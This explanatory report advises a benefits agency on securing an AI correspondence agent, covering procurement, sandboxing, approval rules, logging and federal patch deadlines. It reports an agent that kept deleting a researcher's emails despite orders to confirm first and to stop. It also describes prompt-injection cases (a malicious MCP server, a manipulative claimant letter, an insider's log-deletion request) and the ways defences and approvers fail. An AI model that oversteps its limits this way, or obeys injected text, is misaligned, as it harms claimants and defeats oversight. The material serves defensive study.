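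Agent Audit's 95% detection rate comes from a benchmark that its developers built. In the Langflow comparison, which a rival team ran, manual checking confirmed none of its findings. For example, it had reported dummy keys in test files as real credentials. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, and many of the dangerous data paths in a product like Langflow cross several functions. It found three confirmed flaws in the coding agent Aider, where AgentLens found eight. A scan takes about a second, so it is still worth running on every change, but a clean result does not mean the code is safe.

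AgentLens produced the more useful evidence because it found previously unreported flaws. It followed 70 routes in five popular coding agents and confirmed 44 flaws, 12 of which now have CVE numbers. One of these let a malicious MCP server insert instructions into the agent Roo-Code through its response. Audits averaged 40 minutes per agent. The number of flaws AgentLens missed in those five agents is unknown, but it missed a quarter of the known flaws in OpenClaw.

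Both tools search mainly for mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor can look like normal operation. For example, a mail program is supposed to be able to add recipients to an email. AgentLens also needs the source code and a copy of the agent to attack, so an agency can't use it on a hosted service unless the supplier cooperates.

### Questions for a procurement contract

The six agencies' joint guidance is addressed to developers, vendors and operators of agents, but suppliers don't have to follow it, so the benefits agency has to turn its recommendations into contract terms. Each question below is based on one of those recommendations. The benefits agency should ask for evidence with each answer, such as a sample SBOM or a page of real logs, and write the answers into the contract as duties that apply for the life of the service.

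| Question to the supplier | Recommendation behind it |
|---|---|
| Who publishes each third-party component, and how do you confirm that your copy came from them? | Verify that components come from trusted sources and are up to date |
| Will you give us your register of components, and tell us before you add one or change a hosted service? | Maintain a trusted registry of third-party components |
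| Will you supply an SBOM with every release that meets the 2026 minimum elements, including hashes? | Refer to CISA's SBOM documents when procuring agent systems |
| Can we restrict the agent to named tools and versions, and stop it from downloading anything else while it runs? | Restrict tools to an approved, regularly verified allow list |
| Who writes the tool descriptions, and can we replace them with our own? | Standardise descriptions and avoid persuasive language |
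| Can our staff read a record of every tool call and its result, including calls to hosted tools? | Log tool usage in a human-readable format |
| If a component starts to behave unexpectedly, which of its permissions does the system withdraw without waiting for a person? | Set up triggers that automatically restrict an agent's permissions |
| How quickly can you return us to the last good version? | Provide versioning and rollback |
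| Which outside experts have reviewed your build and release systems, and may we read their findings? | Arrange regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures |
| Which of your publishing and service credentials are long-lived, and how soon do you revoke one after exposure? | Replace static secrets with credentials that expire |

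## Containing, approving and recording tool use

A supplier can give good answers to all these questions and still ship a malicious release. LiteLLM's pipeline signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026, even though the company had tightened its release process after the separate attack in March. The benefits agency therefore has to assume that some tool or agent will eventually do harm, and set up its systems to limit the damage and let staff find out what happened.

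### Isolation by the operating system

The NSA advises organisations to treat every tool execution that MCP triggers as potentially high-risk, and to confine each tool with the operating system's security features. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can deny access no matter what the model requested. The NSA names four features that set such limits.

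| Feature | System | How it restricts a tool |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Linux | Limits the kinds of request the tool can make to the kernel, such as starting another program |
| AppArmor | Linux | Lists the files and network functions that a particular program may use |
| SELinux | Linux | Labels programs and files, and permits only approved combinations of labels |
| AppContainers | Windows | Gives a program very little access beyond the capabilities it has been granted |

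Seccomp cannot filter requests by file path, so it cannot allow access to one case file while blocking another. An agency would normally combine it with AppArmor or SELinux.

These features suit the step in which the correspondence agent writes code to add up a claimant's payments. The code needs one spreadsheet and no network connection or stored keys. If the spreadsheet led the model to write malicious code, that code could access only the spreadsheet. The case-file search is harder to confine because it needs access to the case files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because staff have to configure each new capability and network access weakens the isolation.

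### Separate zones and named destinations

An agency following the NSA's advice to group tools by the sensitivity of their data would put the search of public case law in one zone and the case-file search in another. Staff could let case-law results into the case-file zone as untrusted text, but nothing from a claimant's file should enter the case-law zone.

The NSA recommends routing connections that have to leave the network through a filtering proxy, a server that forwards only requests to named addresses by permitted methods. The firewall blocks all other outbound connections. The correspondence agent's list of allowed addresses might contain only the model supplier and the agency's mail server. Such a list would have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending secrets to models.litellm.cloud, a name that could look legitimate to somebody skimming a log.

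The proxy would have been less effective against EchoLeak, in which the data left through an approved Microsoft service, or against postmark-mcp, which sent its hidden copies through Postmark itself. Agencies should therefore leave off the list any service that fetches any address or accepts uploads from anyone. They also have to decide whether the proxy should decrypt traffic. If it doesn't, it can usually identify only the site a tool contacts, not the full address that the NSA wants agencies to specify. But decryption gives the proxy access to claimants' data, so the proxy would then need protection of its own.

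### Agents that replan until resources run out

Isolation does not prevent agents from overusing the access they have. The scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners in which a malicious tool compromises a second agent begins with such overuse. Planning, retrieval and execution agents pass work to one another without strong validation. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly and hand over ambiguous subtasks, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system. Some operations fail, and agents produce false results that other agents accept as true. One of the agents picks the malicious tool only after these failures.

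Such a loop can grow quickly. If every subtask failed and produced two new ones, a single letter would lead to 1,024 subtasks in the tenth round. At one tool call per subtask, a cap of 50 calls per letter would stop the agents in the fifth round. The cap has to cover every agent working on the letter, including any created during the work, because otherwise each new agent would get another 50 calls.

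The six agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, and defaults that make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. An agent that reaches its limit should also stop and refer the task to a person, since an error message might only make it replan again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable limit in the mode where software reviews its actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

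The NSA notes that a deliberate overload can be hard to distinguish from a busy period, so caps will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. They also won't stop a theft that takes only one search, like the husband's.

### A layered defence tested on OpenClaw

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, measured how much extra layers of defence improved OpenClaw's security. They gave it 47 malicious tasks, such as stealing credentials, disguising commands and reading files outside its workspace, and repeated the tests with six models. They compared OpenClaw on its own with a version that had four added layers:

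1. An allow list lets known safe operations through.
2. A "semantic judge" looks for disguised attacks.
3. A pattern matcher compares each tool call with known attack techniques.
4. A sandbox guard blocks high-risk tools outside a confined environment.

The software combines the results into a risk level. Under the strict setting used in the tests, anything of medium risk or above requires human approval, and a request that nobody answers fails.

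The share of attacks that OpenClaw alone blocked ranged from 17% with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83% with Claude Opus 4.6. With the added layers, the range was 19% to 92%. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the layers. Across all six models, 156 of 282 attempts got past OpenClaw alone, and the layers stopped only 18 of those.

Attempts to leave the workspace were among the hardest to stop. On average the defences blocked 17% of them, and even Claude Opus 4.6 blocked only a third, although this category contained just three tasks. The requests looked like ordinary file access, and a filter that reads a command cannot determine where a symbolic link leads. Because the kernel resolves these links, Shan and colleagues recommend containers, virtual machines and access controls in the operating system.

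The small improvement is not evidence against layering in general, because several of these layers examined the same tool call one step at a time, so an attack spread over harmless-looking steps could get past all of them. A kernel rule or an outbound proxy can still work when such a filter fails. The study also had no real human approvers, so it does not show how many dangerous requests a person would have let through.

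### Actions that wait for a person

According to the joint guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent manipulated by a letter may not ask for approval. Even without an attacker, an agent may not follow an instruction to ask, because the instruction is only text in the model's input. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

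The insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs exploits the same weakness. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it may treat the clean-up as part of the maintenance. Putting the approval rule in the tool-execution code lets the orchestration layer install the patch and hold the deletion. The six agencies recommend quarantining every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has approved it. The approver must be someone other than the requester, or the insider could approve their own request.

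The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages each need an explicit rule, though the rules can differ. The table applies this approach to five of the correspondence agent's actions.

| Action | Impact of an error or attack | Likelihood | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
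|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the sender's own file | Moderate: private data enters the model's input | Low, if the decision service checks the case number | No, but the data stays inside the agency | No approval |
| Save a draft reply | Low | High: drafts often contain mistakes | Yes | No approval |
| Send a reply | High: it may reveal another person's data | Moderate | No | A caseworker approves the recipient, the text and the files it draws on |
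| Request a new bank account for payments | High: a thief may receive the money | Moderate: an obvious target for fraud | Only before the next payment | A caseworker approves after calling the number on file |
| Delete a letter | High: a claimant may lose proof of a deadline met | Low | Not by default | The letter goes to a holding folder for 90 days; permanent deletion needs approval |

Designers can make an action easier to undo. The holding folder lets staff undo a deletion, so the agent can clear duplicates without interrupting anyone. A waiting period before a new bank account takes effect would give the claimant time to object. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that approval prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

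The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Using several agents may add little protection if they run on the same model and read the same letter, because the same text may mislead all of them. A reviewing agent should receive the structured request and the agency's records, but not the letter.

### Approval by habit

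Caseworkers protect claimants only if they read what they approve, and people who face many prompts often stop reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

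Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated reviewer. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and caseworkers might be more careful with real claimants. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline within sessions, which one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

Users in ordinary work approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of the requests are probably safe. Other users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear, and some reports involved both.

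An obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Yan tested one way to do this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

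The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% when people reviewed each action and 54% when a model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore not enough. The benefits agency should set firm prohibitions centrally, such as no access to protected addresses, instead of asking each caseworker to choose.

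Better approval prompts are another option. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different amount of information. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
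| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The tool call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from the summary may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for its effect ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Twelve decisions are also too few to show whether a better prompt still works when a caseworker reaches the hundredth letter.

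In the case of the husband's letter, the prompt "Send reply to claimant?" would give a caseworker no reason to refuse, but "This reply contains an address from another person's file" would. The orchestration layer would have to generate that warning from its own records of which files the agent had opened, because a manipulated model could write a reassuring message instead. Software can also miss the connection. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

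Reviewing tool calls takes time, so the agency has to choose carefully which ones need approval. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 letters a day and the agent makes six tool calls for each. At 33 seconds per approval, checking all 240 calls would take more than two hours. Checking only the 40 replies and two bank changes would take 23 minutes.

Asking people to approve a plan instead of each step would also reduce the number of decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests, so they seem to examine plans more closely. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. A plan to "look up the claimant and reply" would be the same whichever case number the agent later used.

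A model can take over some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

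The benefits agency could use an automated reviewer to screen every tool call and leave caseworkers only the few actions in the table that need approval. The agency should also test how well caseworkers review those actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how often reviewers detect problems, how long they take and how well they recover, instead of assuming that an approval button works. Supervisors could occasionally insert a harmless but clearly improper request, as Anthropic did, and change the prompts or the workload if caseworkers approve it.

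### What to record for each tool call

If a harmful action gets past the reviewers, the agency needs to reconstruct it. MCP leaves most logging to whoever builds the software, so the NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of every tool call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also wants logs to include information about the source of a request. Suppose an outdated link between the couple's cases had let the husband's search through. The log entry could look like this:

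| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and task | 09:14:07, letter 20881 |
| Identity | Correspondence agent, for caseworker 17 |
| Tool and parameters | Case-file search, case 5530 |
| Source | Email from the holder of case 4471, in the model's input at the time |
| Decision | Allowed: the records link cases 4471 and 5530 |
| Result | Hash of the file that the search returned |

An investigator could use the source and decision fields to find the letter and the outdated link within minutes. The hash lets the agency confirm which version of the file the agent received without copying the wife's address into the log. The contents can't be recovered from the hash, so the agency also has to keep the email and the file. An ordinary hash offers little privacy for short values such as a postcode, because anyone with the log could hash every possible postcode and compare the results. A hash that also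 requires a secret key prevents this.

Several agents may contribute to one mistake. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents approve a payment or update a record incorrectly, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error. Including the same task number in every agent's log entries would let staff put the entries in order. Running the task again may not reveal the cause, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

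### Keeping agents away from their own logs

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of an attack, either at an insider's request or because of an injected instruction. Intruders also target records directly, as one did by disabling the audit log on VulnCheck's decoy. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs.

The tool-execution code can send each log entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, and that none of the agent's tools can reach. An intruder who takes over the orchestration server could then send false entries or stop sending entries, but could not rewrite earlier ones. The log server should raise an alarm if the entries stop. Staff can also compare the entries with the case-file system's own log, and should investigate any file access that appears in only one of the two. This comparison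 is in line with the six agencies' advice to use several independent monitoring systems.

### Why complete logs are hard to read

The six agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important entries hard to find. Much of the repetition occurs because the orchestration layer resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If a task starts with 5,000 tokens and each of the next 19 turns adds 1,000, a log that stores the full input each time contains 290,000 tokens, of which only 24,000 are new.

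The layer can store each new piece of text once and refer to it afterwards by its hash. In this example, that reduces the volume by more than nine tenths without losing any text. Summaries also save space, but they may omit the one sentence in a letter that caused the damage. Staff can use summaries to find an entry as long as the original remains available.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved nearly a third of the unsafe requests even though they had a complete log of at most 12 steps. An agency should therefore not expect its security staff to notice an attack by reading a day's log entries. It needs software that flags unusual entries, such as a search for a case number that does not belong to the sender.

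### Federal logging rules under M-26-14

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) changed the logging rules for US federal civilian agencies on 22 May 2026 with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. M-26-14 withdrew a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, which required so much data that it proved too costly and impractical for most agencies. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the old rules' highest logging level (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026).

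Splunk, which sells log software, explains in its guide *M-26-14* that the old rules required agencies to keep logs for 30 months and prescribed particular types. Agencies must now keep logs "searchable" for six months, so that staff can analyse them immediately, and "retrievable" for a year, although staff may have to get them out of an archive first. Instead of prescribing types, OMB lists eleven activities that the logs must support, all for either real-time monitoring or investigation after a suspected compromise.

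The OMB memorandum covers every information system that an agency operates, or that a contractor operates on its behalf, except national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. It therefore covers the correspondence agent and would also cover a hosted replacement. It does not mention AI agents among the systems to log, and discusses AI only as a help to attackers and as a tool for analysing logs. The table matches some of the eleven activities with the records an agent would need.

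| Activity in M-26-14 | Record from the correspondence agent |
|---|---|
| Determine the identity behind an operation | The agent and the caseworker it was working for |
| Identify data that somebody accessed, changed or destroyed | The tool, its parameters and a hash of the result |
| Identify changes to privileges | Every permission granted to an agent or passed to another |
| Detect unusual activity | Refused requests, repeated calls and searches outside the task |
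| Determine the quantity and types of data affected | The files that each task opened |
| Determine how an attack began | The letter or tool result in the model's input |

Ordinary server logs could cover much of the first two rows but not normally the last, because they do not record what text the model was processing when it requested a file. An agency that logs only its servers could establish that the agent opened the wife's file, but not that the husband's email prompted it.

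CISA published the accompanying technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture, in August. In it, CISA warns that logs an agency has collected can still be useless in an incident if they arrive late, lack details or contain only summaries, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA also wants agencies to treat the logging system as critical to security and to keep the original record behind any conclusion an AI tool draws from the logs.

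Agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November 2026, according to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026). Counting from the guide's publication on 20 August, they have to reach the first level of OMB's maturity model by 18 December, the second by 16 February 2027 and the third, "Advanced", by 6 July 2027. The Advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs, but the memorandum's baseline requirements set a minimum of six, so agencies should plan for six.

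One year of retrievable logs may be too short for an agent with long-term memory. If a false address from a letter can stay in memory for two years before it causes a wrong action, the agency has to keep both the letter and the log entry that recorded the agent saving the address for at least that long.

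## Deadlines for patching and checking for compromise

In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) changed how soon federal agencies have to patch security flaws. The deadline depends on both the flaw and the machine that has it. In the most serious cases, agencies also have to check whether somebody broke in before they installed the patch.

### Four questions about each flaw

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the four questions that an agency has to answer:

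1. Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever it is located.
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? The catalog identifies flaws by CVE number.
3. Can attackers automate the attack? This means that they can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw.
4. Does the attacker gain total control? Total control covers everything the vulnerable software does, or access to all information on the system. Anything less counts as partial.

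The answers combine in sixteen ways, each with its own deadline.

| In KEV | Automatable | Control gained | Publicly exposed machine | Internal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
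| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

A flaw with three or more of the four attributes needs a patch within three days, according to Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. This shortcut matches the table exactly. If those attributes include both a KEV listing and total control, the flaw also requires forensic triage, a quick check for signs of a break-in.

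*CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Tenable, extends the triage requirement to every KEV flaw that gives total control. But according to the table, if such a flaw is on an internal machine and attackers can't automate the attack, the agency has 14 days and doesn't have to carry out triage.

The deadlines run in calendar days, as DePinto and Wang note in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*. A flaw that CISA lists on a Friday can therefore be due on Monday.

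CISA has committed to publishing the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, which would leave agencies to determine only whether a machine is exposed. They may have more to do, because CISA's ratings are incomplete. *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that ratings of automation and impact covered only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Its author, Garrity, works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings that fill the gap. If a CVE has no rating, an agency could assume that attackers can automate the attack until it has evidence that they can't.

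The question about control works poorly for an orchestration server because it covers only the vulnerable software and the system it runs on. A flaw that reveals one stored key might count as giving only partial control of the server, even if that key opens every file in the case database. The benefits agency should therefore treat any flaw that exposes stored credentials as giving total control.

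### What the directive replaced and when it applies

ExecutiveGov reports that BOD 26-04 revokes two earlier directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered internet-accessible systems and ranked flaws mainly by a standard severity score. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalog and required agencies to fix every flaw listed in it.

According to Tenable, BOD 22-01 gave agencies 14 days to fix recent flaws and six months to fix those with CVE numbers assigned before the 2021 directive. CISA sometimes set different deadlines, allowing 21 days for the first Langflow flaw in 2025 and three days for the LiteLLM flaw in May 2026. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that BOD 22-01 did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

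The new directive required agencies to start following its rules for KEV entries immediately and to update their wider patching procedures within 60 days. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting all the deadlines in the table.

Each KEV entry has its own due date, so three-day deadlines arrived well before December. CISA listed a Langflow flaw on 7 July and required a fix by 10 July. Fixes for flaws in two add-ons for the website software Joomla were due by 13 July, according to SC Media's *CISA adds iCagenda and Balbooa Forms vulnerabilities to known exploited catalog* (2026). That brief still cites BOD 22-01, which CISA had revoked a month earlier, and an agency's own procedures may need the same correction.

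The August entries show the new distinctions in practice. CISA added six flaws on 26 August (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*). Agencies had three days to fix a flaw that let outsiders run code on Microsoft's SQL Server, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. They had two weeks to fix a Linux flaw useful only to someone already on the machine. On Tuesday 27 October, agencies learned that they had until Thursday to fix exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

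The main change on 7 December is that a three-day deadline will also apply to some flaws that are not in the catalog.

### Contractors and cloud services

BOD 26-04 binds federal civilian agencies and covers systems that others operate on their behalf. If a contractor runs the correspondence agent, the benefits agency is still responsible for meeting the deadlines. The directive doesn't bind the contractor directly unless the contract requires it, according to *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post on the law firm Covington's Inside Privacy blog. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts and decide which ones to change.

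Cloud suppliers face a more direct requirement through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 because of the directive. A supplier that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice of the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

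The rules are stricter for suppliers than for agencies in that suppliers must assume attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. But suppliers have more leeway to reduce the danger without fully fixing the flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet, and to miss a KEV deadline for a valid technical reason. An agency that uses a hosted agent should ask its supplier to report any such exception, since the agency can't inspect the server itself.

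### The same Langflow flaw on two servers

Suppose the benefits agency has two Langflow servers. One runs a public chatbot, and the other is the colleague's prototype, now reachable only from inside the network. Both have CVE-2026-110186, one of the flaws that IBM disclosed in October. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. The flaw lets attackers run any code without an account, so this example assumes that CISA rates it as automatable and as giving total control.

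| | Public chatbot | Internal prototype |
|---|---|---|
| CISA has not listed the flaw | 3 days | 60 days |
| CISA has listed the flaw | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |

If staff take the chatbot off the internet before CISA lists the flaw, its deadline moves from three days to 60. If CISA then lists the flaw, the deadline for both servers becomes three days, even if they stay offline.

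The 60-day period is safe only if CISA lists exploited flaws promptly. Arghire reported attacks through another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September, and CISA had not listed it by 30 October, 59 days later. With the same ratings and the full table in force, an agency could have left that flaw unpatched on an internal server for almost the whole period. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive's guidance does not address attacks that begin before a KEV listing or flaws that have no patch.

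Attackers may also be able to reach an internal server indirectly. The malicious web page described earlier attacked Langflow through an employee's browser, which can be inside the network. A manipulated agent with a tool for opening web addresses might also be able to send a harmful request to the prototype. Since the directive requires agencies to fix flaws as quickly as possible and treats the table's deadlines as maximums, the benefits agency should upgrade both servers together.

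### What forensic triage must establish

CISA's implementation guidance divides the three days into steps, counted from when CISA lists the flaw. The table applies each step, as summarized by Inside Privacy, to the Langflow servers.

| Hours after listing | Recommended step | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether triage applies, call in the response team and set up separate communications | Staff confirm the version and talk by telephone, in case an intruder can read their email |
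| 2 to 24 | Save evidence that would disappear at shutdown, then patch | Staff copy the memory, running programs and open connections before they upgrade Langflow |
| 6 to 24 | Contain the affected systems | Staff block the server's access to the case files |
| 24 to 48 | Analyse the evidence | Staff look for new accounts, scheduled jobs and transfers to outside addresses |
| 48 to 72 | Report the findings and decide whether to escalate | Managers receive a timeline and decide whether to open a full investigation |

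The analysis has to look for unauthorised access to systems, accounts or data, and for signs that an attacker is still present. It also has to establish whether the attacker moved to other machines, left a way to return, or collected and removed data.

Staff collect evidence before patching because an upgrade can overwrite files and a restart erases the memory. The earlier emergency steps for an exposed server put patching or disconnection first. When triage applies, staff can combine the two by disconnecting the server from the network without turning it off, copying the evidence and then upgrading. CISA's guidance warns that containment can alert the attacker, so investigators who want to watch an intruder have a reason to wait. For a server that holds keys to claimants' files, further theft seems the greater risk.

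Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy* quotes CISA's reason for requiring triage: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." Like the remote-access tool on VulnCheck's decoy, a stolen database key still works after an upgrade, because the attacker can use the key from another computer against a database that never had the flaw.

During triage, staff should therefore list every credential the server held. They should replace all of them even if they find no sign of theft, as they should for any Langflow server that has been exposed.

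The search for signs of compromise also has to cover the period before CISA listed the flaw. VulnCheck recorded attacks through one Langflow flaw five months before CISA listed it, so an agency that examined only the previous week's logs could miss a break-in. The six months of searchable logs that OMB now requires would barely cover that case.

### Automated attackers

One reason CISA gives for the shorter deadlines is that AI may reduce the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA names five of the agent-based tools used in recent attacks on federal and state agencies: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

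Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA would not disclose how many federal agencies the AI attacks had affected. Several departments had announced breaches in the preceding weeks, but Greig does not attribute all of them to AI tools. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems in under three hours from choosing the target.

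A three-day deadline can't stop an attacker who moves that fast and starts on the first day. But it shortens the time automated searches have to find the server, which is worth doing when the usual alternative is several weeks. Patching does nothing against a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, and Greig cites an Amazon report that hackers apparently used Cairn to discover such a flaw.

For this reason, CISA's alert also covers measures that work without a patch. It advises organisations to remove systems from the internet where they can, divide their networks, and watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. It also recommends naming people who may carry out pre-approved containment measures. At the benefits agency, that could mean authorising the night-shift engineer to disconnect the Langflow server without waiting for a manager.

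The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) similarly found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks and that the government is still not keeping pace. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices. Faster patching would not have helped, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login step. GAO's 16 policy options include better use of basic security practices and research on identity management for agents.

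### Whether three days is achievable

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

The most cited evidence for their view comes from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. It found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days, about fourteen times the new three-day deadline. But the figures describe organisations in general, not federal agencies, which were already under orders to fix KEV flaws. They also don't measure how quickly an agency could fix a flaw if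 it set other work aside.

CISA officials quote the same figures in support of the directive. They argue that security teams can't keep up because the teams treat too many flaws as urgent. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Butera told reporters that CISA had discussed the deadlines with several agencies beforehand and had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet the longer deadline. Butera also said CISA can help agencies with triage.

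The 1% figure is encouraging, but it comes from a single agency, and even 1% can be a lot of work. An agency with 100,000 vulnerable installations would have 1,000 to fix within three days, although one update often fixes many of them. The share may also be higher for orchestration software. Between 7 July and 4 August, CISA listed three of the Langflow flaws described earlier, each with a three-day deadline.

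The version that fixed the first flaw also fixed the second, so an agency that met the first deadline had to upgrade again only for the third. Staff who keep a product close to its newest version will often have met a deadline before CISA sets it. They still have to do triage where the table requires it, because an intruder may have entered before the upgrade.

Triage may be harder to finish in three days than patching. Upgrading a server can take an hour, but triage requires logs that go back far enough and people who can analyze a copy of the server's memory. A small agency without such people should arrange help from CISA or a contractor in advance.

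### Weaknesses without a CVE number

The directive's deadlines depend on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in particular products. Some flaws in AI features have received them, including EchoLeak and the weakness in Langflow's AI assistant (CVE-2026-110193, which IBM rated 8.8, according to Cornelißen).

The deadlines normally don't cover the benefits agency's own design choices, so none applies to a correspondence agent that can read every case file and follows the instructions in the husband's letter. They also don't normally cover risky default settings that the vendor regards as intended, as ServiceNow did. CISA advises against giving agents broad access but sets no deadline for following that advice.

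An agency could still apply the directive's questions to its own findings. Anyone can write to the correspondence agent, an attacker can automate the letters, and a successful letter reveals some of the case files. Those answers lead to a 14-day deadline for a flaw outside the catalog. If staff can't write a proper permission check in that time, they can switch off the search tool until the check is ready.

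### Servers missing from the inventory

Agencies cannot answer any of the four questions for a machine they do not know about. The directive requires them to identify and tag all their publicly exposed assets, ensure CISA's scanners can reach those assets, and confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter (CISA).

Quarterly confirmation can miss software that one person can install in an afternoon. A Langflow server put online the day after a confirmation could go unnoticed for three months unless a scan finds it. The tagging requirement also covers only exposed machines, although internal ones have deadlines too. A prototype on an employee's workstation could therefore be overdue without appearing on any list the directive requires.

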